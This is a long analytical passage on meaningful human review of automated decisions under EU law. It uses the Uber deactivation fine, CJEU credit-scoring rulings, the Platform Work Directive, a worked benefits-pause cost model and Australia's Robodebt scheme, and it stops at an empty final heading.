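The investigation began in 2020 with a complaint to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud, and when they temporarily or permanently deactivated accounts for low customer ratings. The fraud cases included drivers whom the software flagged as possibly taking unnecessary detours or accepting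 trips they did not intend to complete. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation.

Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed those accounts before any permanent closure. The last point does not contradict the authority's finding on fraud, which covers only temporary deactivation. Uber and the authority directly disagree about drivers with low ratings, because the authority says a computer permanently removed some of them.

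The company also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, so it remains unclear how many drivers were affected. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber added that it had discontinued the policies years ago and that drivers could appeal its decisions.

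A short suspension may still fall under Article 22, even though the driver loses less than in a long one. In its 2024 advice, the Dutch authority said the test is whether a type of decision can significantly affect people, not whether it did in a particular case. By that test, a system that can cut off someone's earnings without warning needs a person in the process even if most drivers are back at work the next day. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

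Uber's appeal was still pending on 8 October 2026, and the outcome is hard to predict. Regulators had announced 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines by May 2026. Nearly two-fifths of that sum had been annulled in court or was still being contested, according to an analysis cited by PPC Land.

Even if the fine is upheld, it will do little to clarify how much influence a reviewer needs, because a company with no reviewer fails both the authority test and the influence test. Together with the 2023 ruling, however, the case shows how one failure can follow the other. Software could suspend a driver before anyone had looked at the evidence, and employees could then make the suspension permanent, even though Uber could not demonstrate what they contributed to the decision.

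### What people must know to contest a decision

A reviewer is more likely to influence an outcome if the affected person can point to the mistake. That is difficult when the person knows only that a computer produced a bad result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice set out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The parties disputed how much the agency had to tell her and whether it could withhold the details as trade secrets. No one argued that human review had kept the decision from counting as automated.

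The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A useful explanation might tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she might not understand it. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her interest against the agency's. A national rule cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure.

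The Court tied this right to the safeguards in Article 22. People need to understand an automated decision before they can contest it or express their point of view. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard as information complete enough to check a decision's accuracy and see how the method led to the result.

For the family that lost its benefit, such an explanation could be short. The agency might say that it had treated January's higher wage as permanent, and that without the increase the payments would have continued. The parents would then know to send proof of the overdue wages. An objections officer who received that proof would have a specific question to answer, which makes it harder to approve the flag without thinking.

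Whether people get this information may depend on how much a human took part in the decision. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, his note on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the Court of Appeal for limiting the GDPR right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. He points to a 2020 Austrian decision that granted an explanation even though the decision-making was not fully automated. He argues that in many situations a person takes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part. *Unequal Uncertainty* reports that the UK has written a similar limit into its legislation. The AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of many decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even where a human was involved.

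If a court applying the influence test accepts a token review as real, the person may lose both the protection of Article 22 and the explanation that would have shown the review was a token. Many people do not know they have these rights. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

### Whether the test is fair to reviewers who agree

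Defenders of the authority test have two good objections. First, influence, unlike authority, usually becomes visible only after people have suffered. In the Uber investigation, the conduct began in 2018, the drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026. Second, a company that wants to comply needs to know whether a system is compliant before using it, and "draws strongly" is not a precise instruction.

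The second objection is that the test may penalise people for being right. Suppose two lenders each receive 200 applications with low scores and refuse 192 of them. At the first lender, staff read the bank statements, telephone applicants whose circumstances are unclear and conclude that the score was right in all 192 cases. At the second, staff approve every refusal within seconds, and the eight exceptions are customers a manager knows personally. A court that looked only at how often refusal followed a low score would find a rate of 96% at both lenders and treat the careful staff and the careless ones alike.

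The Amsterdam ruling mostly answers the second objection. The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost the case even though the company had followed the software. The other three drivers' cases lacked evidence of a human contribution, which a reviewer can make while still agreeing with the software. The careful lender can produce notes of its calls and explain why the bank statements confirmed the score, whereas the careless lender would have to invent this evidence.

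A better test is whether the outcome would have been different if the evidence had been different. A caseworker who confirms 98 correct flags out of 100 has shaped all 100 outcomes if they would have cancelled any flag the file contradicted, but none if they would have confirmed the flags whatever the file contained. On this reading, frequent agreement is a reason to look more closely but does not prove that the reviewer is idle, and the statistics of agreement need separate treatment.

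SCHUFA fits this reading less well. The Court's wording concerns how strongly a lender draws on a score, and a conscientious lender may draw strongly on a score because it is good. But the consequence is that Article 22 applies to the credit agency, which knows how it produced the score and can explain it to the applicant, and not that the lender's staff are punished. This seems reasonable even when the score is accurate, since a person with a correct low score may still want to know what lowered it. This defence of the ruling is weaker where no exception to Article 22 is available, because the score is then unlawful rather than merely subject to safeguards.

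The reply to the first objection only partly succeeds. Organisations can collect evidence of influence early. The Austrian employment service had to defend its advisers' role in a system it had not yet introduced nationwide. An agency could give caseworkers trial files containing known mistakes, such as the family's overdue wages, and see whether they cancel those flags. It could also require a short written reason for each decision, although staff under pressure will soon learn to copy and paste one.

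The influence test is still harder to apply in advance than the authority test. Caseworkers may behave differently once the trial is over and the queue has grown, so a regulator has to check real files later. It probably makes sense to treat authority, training and time as conditions for starting, and evidence of influence as a condition for continuing. The Dutch authority's guidance on human intervention combines the two tests in much this way. According to PPC Land's summary of the 2025 draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it.

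### Where the proposed rewrite of Article 22 stands

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change the legal consequences of finding that no human had real influence on a decision. PPC Land explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under such a text. Uber could have argued that automatic suspension was necessary for its contracts with drivers, without having to explain why an employee could not have looked at each case first. It would still have had to show that the suspensions themselves were necessary, inform the drivers properly and provide human intervention afterwards. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position would gain less from the change, because it usually has no contract with the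 loan applicant. A benefits agency would also gain less, because it relies on legislation rather than a contract.

The distinction between a real reviewer and a symbolic one would therefore still matter, because a company that claimed a human had decided would avoid the conditions and safeguards for solely automated decisions. But more of the protection would come from reviews that people request after the decision has taken effect. None of this is law yet. When the member states agreed their position in October 2026, the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

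## The view that a reviewer must control the consequences

The judge who restored the family's benefit had full authority and clearly influenced the outcome, but only after the family had gone a year without the money. On a stricter view, a review this late does not count as proper oversight, because the reviewer must control what the decision does to people. That requires the power to pause the decision during the review, reverse it from the date of the mistake, and compensate people for any losses that a reversal cannot restore.

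The argument for this view is that if people check automated decisions to reduce risk, as Sterz and colleagues hold, it makes sense to judge the check by the harm it prevents or repairs. A ruling in February comes too late to help a landlord who was owed rent the previous March. Pausing decisions and compensating people can partly substitute for each other, because an agency that holds every doubtful decision for review will have little damage to pay for afterwards, while one that acts first will have more.

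### A reviewer between the decision and its effects

The clearest official support for this view is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's October 2024 advice to the Dutch government on Article 22. It places the human between an automated decision and its effects, rather than between an application and the decision. "Decision" here covers any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, so the "probably ineligible" flag is already a decision, even though the family has not yet noticed anything. The reviewer must judge whether the flag is justified and be able to prevent or change its effects.

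This settles the order of steps. The software produces the flag, a caseworker checks it, and only then does the payment stop or continue.

A flag can have effects beyond stopping a payment. According to the advice, automatically storing or sharing the result of a risk selection for other uses will often be a significant effect in itself, and is prohibited without meaningful human intervention or specific legislation. Suppose the software sends each flag to the housing allowance office immediately. Even if the caseworker holds the March payment, it could be too late to stop the housing office from acting on the same mistake, so an effective pause has to cover the data as well as the payment.

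The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, also stresses timing, describing oversight of a running system as the "critical window" for a person to step in before an output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the EDPS checklist for organisations includes whether operators have authority to suspend an output as well as to override or disregard it. DLA Piper adds that an organisation may call an output a recommendation while its internal process makes it the default. In the benefits agency, the default is whatever happens on 1 March if nobody opens the file.

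The Dutch advice, however, does not require a human check before every payment decision. Dutch administrative law normally gives people a chance to respond before an authority takes certain unfavourable decisions about them. Software cannot predict what they will say, so an agency cannot fully automate those decisions. There is an exception for decisions that set how much money someone owes or is owed, if an objection or administrative appeal can completely undo the harm of a wrong decision.

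To meet that condition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says, the system itself must detect cases in which the harm might be permanent and set them aside. Examples are cases in which people must pay a surprising or relatively large sum at short notice, which could force them into steps they cannot reverse. The agency using the system must give these people a hearing first, and it must consider their income and assets when deciding what counts as large. It must also prevent knock-on decisions by other bodies that would be hard to reverse.

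In effect, the agency may act first where it can fully repair a mistake and must wait where it cannot. This rule is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. Two missed payments are an inconvenience to a family with 20,000 euros in savings and an emergency to one with 300, so a fixed threshold in euros would miss many of the families who most need a pause. To find them, the agency needs information about their savings and debts that it may not have and they may not want to share. A simpler method is to write to every flagged family and ask before stopping any payments. In the example, this would probably also have revealed the overdue wages.

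### Holding a case, changing an output and changing a rule

Pausing a case takes less knowledge than deciding it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks the ways a person can intervene in an automated decision by the mental effort they take. The ranking comes from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann did not test it in experiments. Still, it distinguishes several kinds of intervention that are often all called "override".

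Delaying a single case takes the least effort. Herrmann's example is a warehouse system whose user holds one order until a storm has passed. The caseworker could likewise hold the family's flag until a payslip arrives. They only need to have a reason for doubt and to decide when the case should resume.

Changing the output takes more, because the caseworker must conclude that the family is eligible. Changing the data, a threshold or a rule takes more still, because the caseworker has to predict what the software will do with the change. The caseworker might mark the January wages as a one-off and let the software recalculate the family's entitlement. If they changed the rule for all future families with a single high month, they would have to predict the effect on people whose files they had never read.

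The ranking is a reason to let more people pause a decision than reverse one. A caseworker with three minutes per file may not be able to tell whether a wage rise is permanent, but can notice that it appears in only one month. If the caseworker can only confirm or cancel the flag, they will probably confirm it.

Herrmann also distinguishes an intervention, which is temporary and ends after a set time or event, from an emergency stop. Stopping a whole system can be costly and restarting it can be awkward, so people often let it run even when something looks wrong. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic brakes to prevent unwanted braking near motorway entrances and then forget to switch them back on. A hold on a benefit decision should also be temporary, lasting, for example, until the parents reply or for 30 days, after which someone must decide. Without such a limit, a caseworker could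 use the hold to avoid difficult files indefinitely.

Herrmann's scheme covers changes to what a system does or will do, but not money owed to someone the system has already harmed. A designer who followed it closely would build a good pause button but leave the loan interest unpaid.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) comes closer to covering all three powers. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work such as deliveries and taxi rides. Its rules on human oversight, in Article 10, cover self-employed people as well as employees.

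The protection begins before a worker loses access to the app. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other equally detrimental decision. The recitals define a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including limits on which jobs they can get. Automatic suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would therefore be unlawful even if they lasted only a day.

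Article 10(2) requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee the systems and to ensure they have the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. The Directive makes this protection a legal duty, while the GDPR test leaves it to guidance.

Article 11 then sets out what happens around and after the decision. Suppose a platform suspends a courier's account on 1 June.

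1. By 1 June, when the suspension takes effect, the courier must have a written statement of the reasons. The courier can also discuss them with a contact person who has the training and authority for that role.
2. On 10 June the courier asks for a review. The platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request, so by 24 June.
3. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it without delay and at most two weeks after taking the decision, so by 15 June.
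4. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation for the damage.
5. In any event, it must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or ceasing to use it.

The two deadlines are hard to reconcile. The platform has to correct the suspension by 15 June, nine days before its reply to the courier is due. If a courier asked for a review on 20 June, the correction deadline would already have passed. Read literally, the rule requires platforms to find and correct their own mistakes within two weeks, even if nobody complains. That would be a strong safeguard, but the recital on this Article mentions no such time limit for corrections, and national legislators or courts may have to settle what the rule means.

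A bigger gap is that Articles 10 and 11 do not require the account to stay open during the review. The Directive requires a human decision before the account is closed and a fairly quick answer afterwards, but the courier cannot work while waiting. At 100 euros a day, a courier who waits from 1 to 24 June loses 2,300 euros. Reopening the account does not recover that money, and Article 11 mentions compensation only where correction is impossible. A court might hold that a proper correction includes the lost earnings. Otherwise the courier would have to rely on Article 18, which gives people a right to redress, including adequate compensation, when someone infringes their rights under the Directive.

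Article 11 does not apply to self-employed people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation, because that regulation's rules on review take precedence. The duty to correct a decision also applies only if the decision infringed the worker's rights, so a platform might argue that an honest, well-documented mistake about a detour did not infringe them.

Wrong suspensions may be common. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, and they do not show how much income workers lost before being cleared. But they suggest that platforms suspend first and check later often enough for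 the order to matter.

### Which countries have acted

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, which is a separate issue from human review.

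Even in the four states, the rules are new. 15min's *Nuo sausio* explains that Lithuania's changes on algorithmic management apply only from January. Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Valitsus* that the responsible Estonian minister said the government was adopting the Directive in its minimal form. The Directive lets states give workers more protection than it requires, so a parliament could require accounts to stay open during a review, but a state that adopts the minimum has no reason to add this.

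Couriers in other countries may wait a long time for a national law. Simet and Bacciarelli write that France's labour minister had said the country would be late, and that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, had urged the government to present a draft before the deadline. The EU Court of Justice can fine states for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros over a directive on whistle-blowers. A directive binds states, but it binds companies only through national law. In the meantime, couriers in these countries generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private platform, though they can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

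### Paying or stopping while the review runs

The Directive does not include an automatic pause, and an agency considering one would want to know what it costs. Suppose the benefits software flags 1,000 families, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Each family receives 800 euros a month, and caseworkers need two months to review all the files.

If the agency stops payments first, the 300 entitled families go without 1,600 euros each, or 480,000 euros in total. If it keeps paying until the review is complete, those families lose nothing, but the other 700 receive 1.12 million euros they are not entitled to. On these figures alone, stopping first seems to cost less.

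The two sums are different kinds of loss, though. The agency will pay the 480,000 euros later if its reviewers find all the errors, so the harm to the families is the wait. The agency can also recover some of the 1.12 million euros, so the public loses only the rest. Dividing that remainder by 300 gives the cost of sparing one entitled family two missed payments.

| Share of the 1.12 million euros recovered | Lost to the public | Cost per entitled family |
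|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120,000 euros | 3,733 euros |
| 60% | 448,000 euros | 1,493 euros |
| 80% | 224,000 euros | 747 euros |
| 95% | 56,000 euros | 187 euros |

At 187 euros per family, continuing to pay is easy to defend. At 3,733 euros, the agency would spend less by stopping the payments, paying the missed amount after two months and giving each family 2,000 euros in compensation. Whether to keep paying therefore depends on how well the agency recovers money, and at least as much on how accurate the software is. A pause for everyone makes most sense when the software makes many mistakes. If only 50 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, 950 families would receive 1.52 million euros in error. Even if the agency recovered 60% of that, protecting each entitled family would cost the public 12,160 euros.

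The agency could continue paying only the families that a missed payment would hurt most. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 families have no savings, and the software is wrong about 30% of them too. Continuing to pay these 250 would protect 75 families that are entitled to the money and send 280,000 euros to 175 that are not. The cost per entitled family would be the same as before. This policy is close to what the Dutch advice requires.

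The value of a pause also depends on the review that follows it, and continuing the payments does not help a caseworker understand the file. If caseworkers wrongly confirm 100 of the 300 mistaken flags, those families receive 1,600 euros each during the review and then a demand to repay it. They are no poorer than if the agency had stopped the payments at once, but they now owe money to a public authority, which may add fees or deduct the debt from other benefits.

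### What back payment does not repair

For many families, the extra harm of a two-month wait would be small in money terms. A family that borrowed 1,600 euros for two months at 15% a year would pay 40 euros in interest, and the same payment to all 300 families would cost the agency 12,000 euros. An agency that refuses to cover such costs can hardly argue that it cannot afford them. Other losses are much larger or have no obvious price:

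- A landlord may end a tenancy over unpaid rent, and the family cannot get the flat back when the arrears arrive.
- Parents who can no longer pay for childcare may lose the place, and one of them may have to give up a job.
- Another public body may have refused an allowance because of the flag, and correcting the first decision does not automatically correct the second.
- Months of debt and uncertainty can damage people's health and relationships.

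A reversal that is not fully backdated also leaves part of the benefit unpaid. If the agency's rules let it restore payments only from the date of the objection in mid-April, the family permanently loses the March and April payments.

European data protection law fills only part of the gap. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Regulation. If a decision was made lawfully but is still wrong, the family has to look to national law for anything beyond the arrears. Even if they have a claim, they may need a lawyer to recover 40 euros.

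When the harm could be permanent, supporters consider pausing a decision more important than compensating people later. The Dutch state had to pay large sums in compensation after its childcare benefits scandal, long after many families had suffered harm that money could not undo.

### Cost, delay and fraud

Public agencies have good reasons to resist an automatic pause. Money paid to people who are not entitled to it could have helped people who are. Recovering it is unpleasant for both sides, and a family that has spent 1,600 euros in good faith may be worse off with the debt than if the payments had stopped early. With a six-month backlog of reviews, the 700 ineligible families would receive 3.36 million euros.

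Limiting the amount paid contains this risk. The agency might continue payments for at most two months, or up to 1,600 euros, and require a senior official to approve anything beyond that. The exposure for 1,000 flags then stays at 1.12 million euros however long the queue gets. But once the limit is reached, families again bear the cost of a delay they did not cause. It would be fairer to move a file to the front of the queue before it reaches the limit.

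Delay is one of the better arguments for a pause. At 40 minutes a file, 1,000 reviews take about 89 working days of staff time, which is about two months for two caseworkers or one month for four. If payments continue during the review, using four caseworkers halves the money at risk from 1.12 million to 560,000 euros, so the agency has a strong reason to find the extra staff. If payments have stopped, the agency saves nothing by hurrying, and families go without the money while they wait. It seems right for the agency to bear the financial risk of delay, because it controls the queue. Families who know they are not entitled to the payments gain from prolonging the review, but a deadline for sending in documents can prevent most of that.

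Fraud is a harder problem, because someone who invents a child or uses a stolen identity would benefit from a rule that keeps payments coming until a person has looked at the file. An organised group could submit hundreds of false claims and disappear before the first review. The rule should therefore protect only payments that are already running to people whose identity the agency has verified, and new claims should wait for approval as they do now. A named official could also end this protection if there is specific evidence of deception. A flag from the software should not be enough, because the flag that triggered the review would then also cancel the protection during it.

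A similar difficulty arises on platforms. If a passenger accuses a driver of assault, the company cannot reasonably let the driver keep taking passengers during a two-week investigation. This is a fair defence of the Directive's decision not to keep every account open. The company could still pay the driver's average earnings during a short suspension, as employers do when they suspend staff on full pay. That would protect passengers without depriving an innocent driver of income, though platforms would object to paying people they later dismiss.

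### Who should decide on compensation

The power to compensate raises a different objection, because the reviewer would be spending someone else's money. Caseworkers are trained to judge whether a family is eligible for a benefit, which does not qualify them to set compensation for an eviction. Two of them could award very different sums for the same harm, and a few might be tempted to reward friends. An agency with hundreds of reviewers would also struggle to predict its costs.

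Giving reviewers the power to award compensation might also make them less willing to reverse mistakes. A caseworker who can cancel a flag at no cost to the department has little reason to defend it. If each cancellation also led to a payment from the department's budget, managers would notice who was finding the most errors.

A separate compensation body would address most of these concerns. The reviewer would record that the decision was wrong and from what date, and automatically forward the file. The body would pay a fixed sum or interest for ordinary delays and assess serious losses individually. Fixed sums matter because two hours of a lawyer's time would cost far more than the 40 euros in dispute. Charging the awards to the agency would preserve its financial reason to make fewer mistakes, but would also give its managers a reason to pressure reviewers. Benefits agencies could help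 guard against this by adopting the protection from reprisal in Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive.

Families have to wait again when a separate body handles compensation, and they may find it hard to understand why the person who admits the mistake cannot pay for it. An agency could let reviewers award small amounts immediately, perhaps up to 200 euros for interest and late fees, and send only larger claims to the separate body. The caseworker in the example could then award the loan interest in the same letter that restores the benefit.

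These replies defend the view but also change it. They make a good case that someone must be able to compensate the family, but not that the reviewer must. Article 11 of the Directive likewise places the duty to compensate on the platform without specifying who in the company decides. Pausing is different because it helps only before the harm occurs, and the first-line reviewer may be the only person who sees the file in time. If that reviewer needs a budget office's permission to continue a payment due the next morning, the payment will probably stop.

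## The view that power must reach the system, tested on Robodebt and Michigan

A caseworker with every power over the family's file could hold the March payment, cancel the flag and award the loan interest, but on 1 April the software would make the same mistake about another family. Some people therefore argue that power over single cases is not oversight if the same fault recurs in the next one.

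On this view, a reviewer who suspects a systemic fault must be able to escalate it to someone who is obliged to answer, and someone must be able to suspend the system. Otherwise, caseworkers have to correct each case separately. If the wage error affects 300 families and each correction takes 40 minutes, that is 200 hours spent repairing damage that changing one rule would have prevented. Correcting individual cases can also prolong a fault, because a family that gets its money back usually stops complaining.

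### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

People often use "human in the loop" for two different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what would happen if the person did nothing. In the first job, no decision would be made, because the person is a necessary step in the process. A caseworker who must click "approve" before a payment stops has this job, even if they never read the file. In the second, the system would produce a decision anyway, but the person can prevent or change the result, as when a caseworker has until midnight to veto an automatic stop.

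Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for corrective work, in which someone is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. The caseworker who reviews individual cases is part of the process that needs overseeing. One person can do both jobs, but they would be checking a process they help to run, which makes conflicts of interest and automation bias more likely. Baum and Laux suggest that someone at a higher level, with more distance from the daily work, should compensate for this.

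On their reading, the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR points to a gate and Article 14 of the AI Act to an overseer. This fits the wording of Article 22, but courts have since required the person at the gate to do more than be present.

Timing also matters, so an agency needs both people who watch the system as it runs and people who read the logs every week. The first group can change the decision in front of them, while the second can change only later ones. An analyst who discovers the wage error in mid-April is too late to save the family's March payment, but can keep the faulty rule from running again on 1 May.

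Gaube and colleagues' framework of real-time, systemic and compliance oversight shows how these people might work together. An overseer who finds a risk they cannot reduce alerts another layer of oversight. In the framework's hospital example, a radiologist corrects a wrong report and flags the pattern. A clinical lead then suspends the AI tool for the affected diagnoses and informs the technical team and the vendor. The tool stays in use for everything else, so suspension does not have to mean switching off the whole system.

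Gaube and colleagues also tried the framework on a hiring system and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. A diagram of layers can show where a flag should go, but someone still has to require one named person to answer it.

### When the AI Act requires an organisation to stop

Article 26(5) of the AI Act makes suspension a legal duty. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it in line with the supplier's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed could put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, without undue delay.

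The organisation does not have to prove the system is faulty before it stops using it. A benefits agency with 50 reports of the same wage error would struggle to claim it had no reason for concern. But it might argue that the risk was acceptable, because the Act relies on EU product law, under which a risk counts only if it exceeds what is reasonable for the product's purpose. Every large system makes some mistakes, and the Article sets no limit on how many are acceptable.

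The duty also falls on the organisation as a whole. Article 26(5) does not specify which employee must decide on suspension, and it gives the caseworker who noticed the error no right to a reply. An agency could comply by appointing someone to collect reports and act on them, but it could also leave the reports in 50 inboxes until one reached a manager.

The Act is also limited to AI systems. Much of the harm in Australia and Michigan came from dividing one number by another, so a similar scheme in Europe might fall outside the duty.

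### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian programme to recover supposed overpayments of social security. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ran under several names until late 2019. Researchers often compare it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it came about. Much of this account comes from the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

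The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, with the income that recipients had declared each fortnight. If the totals differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, assume a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 200. The person earned 26,000 dollars in total, an average of 1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

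| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight without work | 0 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 600 dollars | 200 dollars |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 7,800 dollars | 2,600 dollars |
| Benefit already paid | 7,800 dollars | 7,800 dollars |
| Debt | 0 dollars | 5,200 dollars |

The person owes nothing but receives a demand for 5,200 dollars, or 5,720 with the 10% penalty the system could add. Australian law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight, so averaging was reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits move in and out of work. The mistake resembles the one in the family's case.

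Before Robodebt, the department already compared the two sets of figures and used discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, asked the employer for details. The officer might then raise a debt.

Robodebt removed most of this work. The department now treated the employer's figure as sufficient evidence unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

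Many people did not respond. Some had moved, and others thought they had finished with the benefits office years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. It was then sending about 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

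### Tribunal rulings that settled one debt at a time

Recipients could ask the department to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department carried out each order but kept averaging other recipients' income.

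It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. An appeal by the department to the second tier would have made the rulings public. The inquiry found that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, was "shielded from the adverse publicity", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

The law already required the head of the Department of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed to refer significant legal errors from one to the other. But nobody outside the departments checked whether this happened. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at the Department of Human Services, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a 2017 ruling that such debts were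 legally unenforceable.

Few people reached the tribunal. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that only about one wrong decision in 2,000 reached external review. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who criticised averaging while the scheme was running, blames the low number partly on the two rounds of internal review that people had to complete first. The department also refused or delayed the formal decisions people needed to go to the tribunal.

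In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court said the government could have avoided the distress by heeding the tribunal's rulings or, if it disagreed, appealing them so that a court could decide.

### Legal warnings that led nowhere

People inside government had questioned the method before the first notice went out. What happened to their warnings matters as much as the tribunal cases, because the lawyers were commenting on the whole system rather than one person's debt.

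- In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that the resulting debts could be wrong.
- In February 2015, ministers received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said that it would not, and did not mention averaging. The inquiry found that proposal misleading, as the legal magazine LSJ reports.
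- In early 2017, after widespread press coverage of wrong debts, a departmental lawyer advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The advice cited no legislation or case to support this.
- In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz said in a draft that the method was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

Junior and middle-ranking staff also had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who raised concerns about the lack of testing in 2014. Other public servants told the inquiry they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

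The policy changed after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling on income averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the responsible minister announced an end to debts based solely on averaged income.

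The Commonwealth Ombudsman's part in Robodebt suggests that a central watchdog may not help much when the department under investigation controls what it is told. The Ombudsman was independent, investigated the scheme as a whole and asked whether it was legal. The department supplied the weak advice of 2017 and, when pressed for earlier advice, explained away the 2014 warning with a false account of what had changed. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report left out the legal question, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

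The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government's formal response, repeated the verdict. Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations concern unanswered warnings. It recommended that managers review and respond to feedback from front-line staff, and that senior officials see tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department either have it finalised or record why not. The Commission also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

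### What Australia has repaid

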